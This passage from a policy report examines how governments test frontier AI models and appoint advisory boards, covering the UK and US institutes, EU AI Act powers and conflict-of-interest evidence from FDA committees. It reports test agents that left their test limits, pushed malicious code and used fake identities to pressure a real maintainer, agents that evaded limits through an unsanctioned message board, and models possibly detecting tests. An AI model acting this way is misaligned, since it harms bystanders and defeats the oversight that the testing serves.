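The institute reports privately to the developer, before the release if there is time. The developer's engineers can point out mistakes, fix a weakness and ask for another test. The developer then decides whether to release the model.

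The public may learn the results from the developer or the institute. The developer can summarise them in its system card, a document that many companies publish with a new model, and it chooses what to include. The institute can also publish its own account, leaving out company secrets and anything that would help an attacker. The British and American institutes did this in November 2024, four weeks after the release of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had jointly tested. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards.

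### The UK institute's testing incident

Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that it had been testing models' hacking skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but some agents had already been acting outside the test's limits for a sustained period.

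The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

The institute published a statement a week later and changed its procedures. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute saw "a shift in the risk landscape" because agents could now cause harm without anyone deliberately misusing them. Parliament received a written statement on 7 September.

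The institute deserves credit for finding the problem and publishing it within a week. But it had given internet access to models that lacked their usual protections, and at first it didn't notice that they were attacking someone. An institute that asks companies for unprotected models has to contain them at least as well as the companies do. If it can't, companies have a legitimate reason to refuse the request.

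### What the voluntary agreements contain

NIST announced the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The US institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. NIST published a summary of the agreements but not the memoranda themselves.

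In May 2026 the US centre added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its testing arrangements, bringing the number of companies to five. A spokesperson said the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). All five arrangements were voluntary, but companies became less and less free to refuse over the following weeks.

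In early June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order stated that the process would not become a licensing regime. Later that month, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet. The White House had nevertheless asked the company to release its new models in stages.

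OpenAI agreed to a limited release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relayed a memo in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". Two weeks earlier, an export control directive from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Seeing this gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept a voluntary request.

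By July, the White House was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, officials met technology executives to finalise a security review of models before their release. *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported that the review would cover only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Leaving out open-weight models is a strange choice for a pre-release review, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

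Britain's arrangements are looser and broader. The AI Security Institute lists testing leading systems before their public release among its main jobs. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's record of the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The government also published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Both are short and not legally binding, and they deal largely with the use of AI in public services and the economy. OpenAI's also includes a commitment to share technical information with the institute.

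Google DeepMind went further in December 2025 with a new memorandum, which the AI Security Institute describes as expanding an existing partnership into research. The company said it would share models, data and ideas with the institute's scientists and publish joint work with them on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning and AI's effects on people's emotions. Scientists who work with a company every week learn much more about its models than they would from two weeks of testing before each launch. But they also become co-authors with employees of a company whose products their colleagues have to judge, so the institute should keep the scientists who collaborate with the company separate from those who judge its products.

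The published documents omit the terms that would show how strong the agreements are. The public doesn't know how many days of testing a company must allow, whether it can delay or edit a report, or what happens when the two sides disagree about a danger. It is also unclear whether a "major new model" includes one that the company uses only internally. In a September letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). They had got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. This happened inside the company, so an agreement that takes effect shortly before a public release could easily have come too late to prevent it.

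### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. One of these, in Article 91, lets it demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In its request, the Office must give reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fine for refusing.

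Article 93 allows the Commission to act on its findings. It can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict or recall the model. At each stage, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a formal demand.

These powers are much stronger than those of the British or American testers, but they may not apply before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission could respond that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including its development. A company could still make a credible case in court for keeping an unreleased model private, and the model would probably be on the market long before the court ruled.

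The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it promise to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it, although they can sometimes send the full version a few weeks later. The EU can also demand access to the model itself after release, whereas Britain often gets access before release but has no power to demand it, even after release.

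Four months is a short time to request documents, find them inadequate, consult the board and test a model. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, and it protects the confidentiality of what companies hand over, so the Commission could use Articles 91 and 92 without outsiders knowing. Companies might also volunteer information to avoid a formal demand, which would be a success for the law even if the Commission never formally used it.

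### The White House asks to go first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

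The British government played this down. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so cooperation with the industry had not collapsed.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, the version of the same model that Anthropic released for general use. The British institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. It could have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the stricter safeguards would have blocked much of the work it most needed to do. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, did test how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. British ministers could read about METR's findings but had no results from their own scientists.

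Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the institute's second blow of the month.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.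 Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

The request had a sensible argument behind it. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the government will want to fix them before many people can use the model. But this concern applied poorly to the British institute. It works with the intelligence services of a close ally, it tests models to warn people about such flaws, and much of the vulnerable software runs in both countries. The institute's July incident would have been a better reason for caution than the nationality of the companies.

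The official's explanation also left room for a compromise, because American testers could go first without excluding the British. But if the United States uses the whole 30 days before a release, the British can test the model beforehand only if the company delays the release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access to models without getting into trouble with the administration, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited the Telegraph as saying that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and also reported that the change covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump's representatives,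 Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 since its launch, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and nobody has published the date of the White House's request. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" them. The companies may not have seen much difference between the two after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June.

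Narayan got access back by persuading the White House, which can change its mind again. Britain now needs the goodwill of both the companies and the American government. Its institute has spent three years building good relations with developers, but these did not stop it from losing access in September.

### What access made possible

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has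 stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The institute needed special access to find this out. OpenAI let it test the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do but not what an ordinary customer could make them do. With the safeguards on, repeated refusals could have hidden the difference between Astra and the older model. The institute's result also supports OpenAI's classification of the two Astra models as "critical" cyber risks.

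The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute disclosed both problems. A company with an alert security team might well have stopped the same attack, but few small companies have one.

The report appeared about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company and the British government may have known the main results earlier, but hospitals and businesses that needed to improve their defences had to wait for the report. It also covers only OpenAI's models. The institute said it expected to test other companies' models in future. Until it does, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at hacking or OpenAI was simply the first company to let the institute run this test.

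### Does relying on goodwill make testers too gentle?

A developer that dislikes a tester's report can hand over its next model late, keep more of the safeguards on or refuse access altogether, and it doesn't have to give a reason. A tester who knows this may soften a report without falsifying a result, for example by choosing a milder word or giving the company another week to comment. The tester might also drop an experiment that annoyed the company last time. Outsiders would find these decisions very hard to detect.

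The American record gives the critics some support. In 2025 the US centre published a long and unflattering comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, which it could do without DeepSeek's permission because the models were open-weight. That year the public learned of the centre's findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products mainly from the companies themselves. But the centre also has a mandate to follow the competition with China, which could explain the contrast even if the centre had no fear of losing access.

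The British institute has been willing to embarrass its partners. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the two governments reported that publicly known methods defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. In August 2026 the institute named Anthropic and OpenAI when it described the attack on the software maintainer. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about that incident. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the test, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they explained the better behaviour of newer models differently. One possible explanation is better training. The other, which is much less flattering to a developer, is that the models may have detected that they were being tested.

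Four weeks after the institute's August statement, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. The White House's wish to get access first explains this better than a desire to punish the institute does, since the statement also named OpenAI, which still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Even so, developers in a voluntary system can withhold access as punishment, and testers will think about that possibility even if it has never happened.

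Defenders of the voluntary system say that compulsion would reduce cooperation. In October 2025, a peer asked whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, stressed the institute's research and the role of existing regulators. In August 2026, after the July incidents, Narayan still defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

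A law can make a company hand over documents and open an interface, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that the model performs far better with a particular tool, or that something odd happened in training last week. Developers could also delay or withhold releases in a country that requires access, and Britain is a smaller market to lose than the EU.

But this argument assumes that a legal right would replace cooperation, when the right could support it. Bank supervisors have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, yet they still spend much of their time in ordinary conversation with its staff. The bank cooperates partly because it knows the supervisor could insist. AI developers also have their own reasons to keep helping, since the institute finds faults their staff have missed and has knowledge from the intelligence services that developers can't get elsewhere.

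A British law might not have restored access in September. If the White House's instructions had conflicted with that law, an American company would probably have obeyed the White House and risked a British fine. But it would have had to explain its refusal, and it could have told the White House that British law required it to share the model. No such law existed, so Anthropic could decline to comment without breaking any rule.

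Britain would do best to give its institute a short list of legal rights, whether or not Parliament also creates the separate regulator that MPs have proposed. The institute should have the right to obtain a version of each frontier model without safeguards, take at least 20 working days to test it, and publish its main findings after removing secrets and anything useful to attackers. It should also have access to powerful models that a company uses only internally. Joint research, conversations between engineers and early looks at unfinished models could stay voluntary. Companies could still withdraw this cooperation after a harsh report, but the law would require them to provide their models for testing.

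## Appointing an advisory board

An institute that gets its models from developers and its budget from ministers has reasons to keep both happy. An advisory board can include people who depend on neither and are free to say when the institute or the government is wrong. Whether they do depends on what the government asks them, whom it appoints and on what terms, and whether anyone has to respond to their advice.

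| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce's expert advisory board, 2023 | 7 at first | The government, by invitation | A minister's decision |
| US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 at first | The commerce secretary, after public nominations | Repeal by Congress |
| US AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 (limit 35) | The homeland security secretary, by invitation | The secretary's decision; dissolved in January 2025 |
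| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, appointed 2026 | 13 and two co-chairs (limit 24) | The president | Expiry in January 2027, unless the president extends it |
| EU scientific panel, 2026 | 60 | The European Commission, after an open call | A change to the AI Act |
| EU advisory forum, 2026 | 174 | The European Commission, after an open call | A change to the AI Act |
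| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | 40 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's nominees | A General Assembly decision |
| Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | Nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Each government or organisation | An end to the report |

### The question

A board's question should be chosen before its members, because the question determines who is qualified to answer. The US Department of Homeland Security followed this order in 2024. According to its *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board would advise on the security of the country's critical infrastructure "in its use of artificial intelligence". That infrastructure includes power stations, airlines and telephone networks, so it made sense to appoint people who run them.

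President Trump's science council shows what can go wrong when a board's task changes after its members are appointed. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 members in March and assigned them to study what new technologies mean for American workers. By November the president had also commissioned the report on AI risks from them. Members who run chip and software companies know a good deal about their industry's demand for labour, but none of the 13 has made a career of studying how AI systems fail or how people misuse them. The president might well have chosen different members if the risk report had been the first task.

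The British taskforce gave its board no specific question to answer. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that the members would connect AI research with national security. Three of the seven were serving officials, including the director of GCHQ. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also helping to organise the Bletchley summit for the prime minister, which the taskforce presented as evidence of good coordination. A board like this can quickly get access to decision-makers in Whitehall, but it is badly placed to criticise the government because many of its members work for the government.

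Governments also need to decide whether they want facts or recommendations from a board. Scientists can say what a model does and how certain the evidence is, but they have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept for faster growth. The UN panel, like the International AI Safety Report, keeps to the facts. It must write a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any. The EU split the two jobs between a scientific panel of experts, who assess models and their risks, and an advisory forum, where companies, campaigners and academics debate how to apply the law.

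### Size, and whom the members speak for

If speaking time in a two-hour meeting is divided equally, each member of a seven-person board gets about 17 minutes, compared with two minutes on a board of 60 and about 40 seconds on a board of 174. Large boards therefore do their substantive work in small groups, which gives much of the power to whoever picks the groups.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the EU's scientific panel to 60 people. It requires at least one member from every EU country that has a qualified applicant, and no more than three from any country. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The European Commission's list of members shows that all 27 EU countries have a member and that 11 of the 60 are nationals of other countries, one fewer than the maximum. For a particular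 task, however, the Commission can, after consulting the panel's chair, appoint just a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. This lets it choose the three people whose opinion it will get. The members can offset this by starting work on their own initiative.

Under American law, an expert whom an agency appoints for their own judgment usually becomes a "special government employee" and is subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest. Someone appointed to represent an interest is not, because representatives are expected to be partial. The homeland security board had only representatives, and its founding notice barred members from serving as special government employees. The head of a chip company could therefore advise the secretary on AI without following the disclosure and recusal rules that would bind a part-time academic adviser.

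The EU's panel members serve as individuals. Throughout their term, they may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could reasonably look like a conflict, including those of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules do not expressly forbid owning shares in a provider, but members must declare them. Former employees of providers are eligible, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a past would have kept some of the best-informed people off the panel.

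Members of the advisory forum represent interests, so balance matters more than detachment. *Article 67*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the forum to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small companies and others. Civil society groups doubt that it is. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL has a seat on the forum and an obvious interest in seeing more groups like itself there. Its count also doesn't show whether the forum is balanced, because universities are non-commercial too and some trade associations register as non-profits. The members have since divided the leadership more evenly. In November they elected one co-chair from a digital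 rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The next table counts the members of four boards by their main job at the time. It leaves out the homeland security secretary, who chaired that department's board, and the two officials who chair the current science council. The figures for Trump's first-term council come from *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026).

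| Board | Companies and investors | Universities | Non-profits and professional bodies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce board, 2023 (7) | 1 (14%) | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) | 3 (43%) |
| US homeland security board, 2024 (22) | 13 (59%) | 1 (5%) | 5 (23%) | 3 (14%) |
| US science council, first Trump term (15) | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | 0 | 0 |
| US science council, March 2026 (13) | 12 (92%) | 1 (8%) | 0 | 0 |

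A few people were hard to classify. Clifford counts as an investor because he co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, but he also chaired a public research agency. Counting him under government instead would give it four of the seven British seats. Several of the 12 company people on the current science council are former chief executives.

The table omits the EU's scientific panel because the Commission says only that "most" members work in academia and the rest in the public sector, independent research or civil society. The share from AI companies should be zero.

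### Company executives on the board

Chief executives filled most of the American seats. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, listed the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia, Alphabet, IBM and Delta Air Lines among the members of the homeland security board. There are decent reasons to appoint executives. They know what their companies will release next year, and professors don't. They can also act on the board's advice. If the head of an airline helps to write guidance on AI in flight operations, at least one airline will probably follow it. Executives may also have more influence with a president who ignores academics, especially if they are about to build a factory.

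Many of the board's members will gain or lose money depending on what it says. At least eight of the 13 people on the science council run, founded or invest in companies that build AI models or sell the chips, servers and computing power behind them. Those companies' sales depend on AI developers continuing to expand. If the honest conclusion of the risk report were that developers should slow down, these members would have to recommend a step that would cost their shareholders a great deal.

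Chief executives also know less about their companies' technology than some of their colleagues do. Taylor points out that earlier presidents' councils usually took chief technology officers and heads of research from industry. In Trump's first term, only two of the seven industry members were chief executives. The present council shares the industry's financial interests but has little of its inside knowledge. Very few members do research as their daily work, and none come from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers whose models caused several of the year's most serious incidents.

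A seat on the board also gives its holder regular access to ministers or the president. A researcher from a small university loses more by being left out than the head of a large technology company, who already has that access.

Executives belong on boards that advise on how companies should use AI, since they will have to carry out the advice, but they should not serve on boards that judge the dangers of products they sell. Those boards can still learn what executives know by calling them as witnesses. Under the EU's rules, if three panel members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. An executive can answer questions about an unreleased model at a hearing and leave before the members decide.

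### What drug committees show about financial ties

Nobody has measured how financial ties affect advice on AI, but researchers have studied the question in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The members vote in public and have had to disclose relevant ties to the drug's maker, called the sponsor, and to its competitors, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same question.

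In 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues published the first large comparison of disclosed conflicts and votes, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They examined the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Across all the meetings, 28 per cent of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1 per cent of committee members stayed out of a meeting because of a conflict. When the researchers recalculated the votes without the conflicted members, the margin became less favourable to the drug in most of the meetings they could analyse, but the majority position did not change in any of them.

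Several of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against industry influence on medicine. They had no motive to report that removing the conflicted members would not have changed any decision, so the result is easier to trust.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed a much larger set of votes in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2014). The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members without financial ties had about a 52 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor. The chance was about 63 per cent for members with ties only to the sponsor, and about 84 per cent for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for its competitors. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more likely to favour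 the sponsor than members with no ties.

At these rates, the sponsor can expect 12 × 0.52 = 6.24 votes from a committee of twelve if nobody has ties. If three members have ties to the sponsor alone, it can expect (9 × 0.52) + (3 × 0.63) = 6.57 votes, about a third of a vote more. The last column below gives the chance that at least seven members favour the sponsor, assuming that each person votes independently.

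| The three members in question | Expected votes for the sponsor | Chance of a majority for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Have no ties | 6.24 | 44% |
| Have ties to the sponsor alone | 6.57 | 52% |
| Sit on the sponsor's own advisory board | 7.20 | 67% |

On an evenly divided committee, a third of a vote raises the sponsor's chance of winning by eight percentage points. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because members hear the same evidence and tend to agree, so many votes are lopsided and three people seldom decide them. This would also explain why Lurie and colleagues found that conflicts affected margins without changing results. Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire experts who already like its drugs.

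The evidence applies best to a board that votes on a named product, as the EU's scientific panel can when it decides whether to warn the AI Office about a particular model. Most AI boards instead write general advice by consensus, so there is no vote to count, and a member can influence the draft long before anyone objects to it.

Pham-Kanter's most reassuring result may not apply to AI. A doctor who consults for five drug companies has little reason to favour one of them, because what helps one may hurt another. But if a board is deciding whether every developer should submit its models for testing before release, the requirement would burden all of them, so an adviser with ties to five developers has more reason to oppose it than an adviser with a tie to one. Financial ties in AI are also much larger. Fewer than one in five of the consulting arrangements that Lurie and colleagues examined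 were worth more than $10,000, whereas a founder on the science council may own billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company that the advice affects. It is reasonable to expect a stronger bias than in medicine, though nobody has the data to say how much stronger.

Governments can learn from the drug studies to look at what a member's ties consist of. Past consulting fees from several companies are a small concern, but a current role with the one company under discussion is serious enough that the member should not take part in the decision.

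### Choosing, keeping and paying members

A government that invites people can have a board within weeks; the British taskforce announced its board after 11 weeks of work. An open call takes much longer. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) records that the Commission invited applications for the scientific panel in June 2025, closed the call in September and announced the members on 1 June 2026. The forum's members also waited until then, nine months after their own call closed. ECNL objected that in the meantime the Commission had worked on guidelines for high-risk AI, and the EU had negotiated changes to the AI Act, without the structured advice the law provided for.

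An open call takes longer, but it finds people whom ministers don't already know. The European Commission chose the forum's members from more than 700 applications. The UN's call drew over 2,600 candidates for 40 places, and its rules allow no more than two members from the same country or organisation. Governments could also object to the UN's list, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel therefore began work with a mandate from most governments, but over the objection of the United States, whose companies' models it will report on.

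A government that needs a board quickly can invite five or six people to serve for six months, run an open call in that time, and let the invited members apply like anyone else. It should also keep a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not selected, as the EU does. When a panel member leaves, the European Commission can appoint a replacement from its list without running another open call.

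Who can end a member's term early matters more than how long the term is. Members of the homeland security board could serve up to three two-year terms, but they served "at the pleasure of the Secretary". In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. The board had planned to meet quarterly from May 2024, so it had time for about three meetings. The EU's panel members also have two-year terms, but the Commission may end their membership early only if they resign or break the rules on independence and confidentiality. They still depend on the Commission for reappointment, so an expert who wants another term may hesitate to embarrass it in the second year. Non-renewable four-year terms, with half the seats falling vacant every two years, would remove that worry and still bring in new people.

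The science council has a different weakness, a two-year limit. Under the order in the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the whole council ends on 23 January 2027 unless the president extends it. Trump named the first members 14 months after the order, so they will have had ten months if the council lapses. Congress required the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so a president can leave its seats empty but cannot abolish it.

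Members of the science council receive travel expenses but no pay. At least nine of them are billionaires, according to Scientific American, and can easily serve unpaid. Professors can also manage it if their university counts the service as part of their job. It is much harder for people who work for small charities or on short contracts, so a board that doesn't pay will tend to attract people whose employers, such as AI companies, will gladly pay for their time.

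Paying board members costs little compared with an institute's other work. Twelve members who each worked 20 days a year at £600 a day would cost £144,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the UK institute's budget. The EU pays its rapporteurs and contributors, but only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts who investigate a dangerous model on their own initiative must do so in their spare time. Self-initiated work has the stronger case for payment, because a panel is most useful when it notices something the Office has missed, and the Office can always pay someone to study its existing concerns.

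### Open meetings and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States has the most detailed law on advisory boards. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it suspected that hundreds of committees were giving industry private access to officials. The Act covers most groups that a federal agency or the president sets up or uses to get advice from outsiders.

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to the committee's functions. The agency must also have safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. Each committee needs a public charter, which lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise. The agency normally announces meetings at least 15 days ahead, lets the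 public attend and submit statements, keeps detailed minutes and makes the committee's papers available. A federal officer approves the agenda and must attend. The agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified material, trade secrets and a few other things, but it has to give its reasons.

The National AI Advisory Committee worked under these rules, held its meetings in public and published its recommendations. The homeland security board did not, because the department's founding statute lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Act, and the secretary exempted the board "in recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter". The Act already allows an agency to close sensitive discussions, such as how someone could black out a city, so the exemption mainly removed the duties to explain each closure, publish the other papers and balance the membership. The heads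 of rival companies could then meet a cabinet secretary in private four times a year, and smaller competitors and the public had no way to know what they asked for.

The president's order on the science council says the Act applies "insofar as" it may, and also asks for members with "diverse perspectives". The council has 12 company people and one university scientist, which hardly looks balanced. Proving this in court would be difficult, because judges have in some cases found the Act's "fairly balanced" requirement too vague to apply, though they do enforce it in extreme cases. In October 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken the Act's rules on balance and openness. The White House could avoid a similar dispute by filling the council's nine remaining places with researchers and critics, though the company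 members would still have half of the 24 seats.

Openness also has drawbacks. Experts are less willing to admit doubt or change their minds in front of journalists, and a company won't discuss an unreleased model in public. As a compromise, the EU's panel meets in private, but the Commission must publish the members' names and CVs, the panel's rules of procedure and its opinions, apart from business secrets and "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is broad enough to hide almost anything. Otherwise the arrangement is sensible for a technical board, since outsiders learn more from a signed opinion than from watching people work towards it. There is less reason for a forum of interest groups to meet in private, because its members speak for others, who should be able to check what was said on their behalf.

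### Whether the government must answer

British ministers have no general duty to respond to an advisory board, and the homeland security secretary had none either. But under American law, the president must tell Congress within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The order on the science council delegates most of the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to the energy secretary but leaves this one with the president. If the council publishes its report on AI risks, Congress can therefore ask for a reply. A year is a long wait, though, when a developer may release several new models in that time.

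The EU's scientific panel has a stronger right than any other board in the table. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. Meeting those conditions would put extra duties on the developer. One condition is high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations.

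Suppose several members believe that a new model can break out of the systems meant to contain it. They write down the facts, their reasons and a contact point at the developer. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members (half plus one) must then vote for the alert, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, and the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its legal powers over the developer. If it decides to act, it first informs the board of member states, and the panel's secretariat picks three members to advise on the case. Otherwise, the Office closes the alert.

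The members may find it hard to gather enough evidence to persuade 30 colleagues. They cannot demand anything from a developer, but a rapporteur can ask the Commission to do so if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to consider whether the request is necessary and proportionate. In both procedures, the two weeks start only when the Office considers the submission complete, and it can ask for more information at any point before it decides. A panel that needed documents first and an alert afterwards could easily spend two months on a model the public was already using.

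So far the panel has used a less formal route. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The panel's members had been in post for about four months when they helped to write these legally backed questions. The British and American boards never had that opportunity, because nobody they advised could compel an answer.

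This worked because the AI Office already wanted to investigate. The alert procedure is for cases where the experts are worried and the officials are not. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require them when it closes an alert. It is also unclear from the rules whether the public will ever learn of an alert. The Commission could fix both problems by promising to publish a short explanation, without business secrets, each time it closes an alert. Britain could partly achieve the same result without a new law if ministers answered their institute's advisory board within two months, as they already do for select committees.

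## Running a consortium with industry

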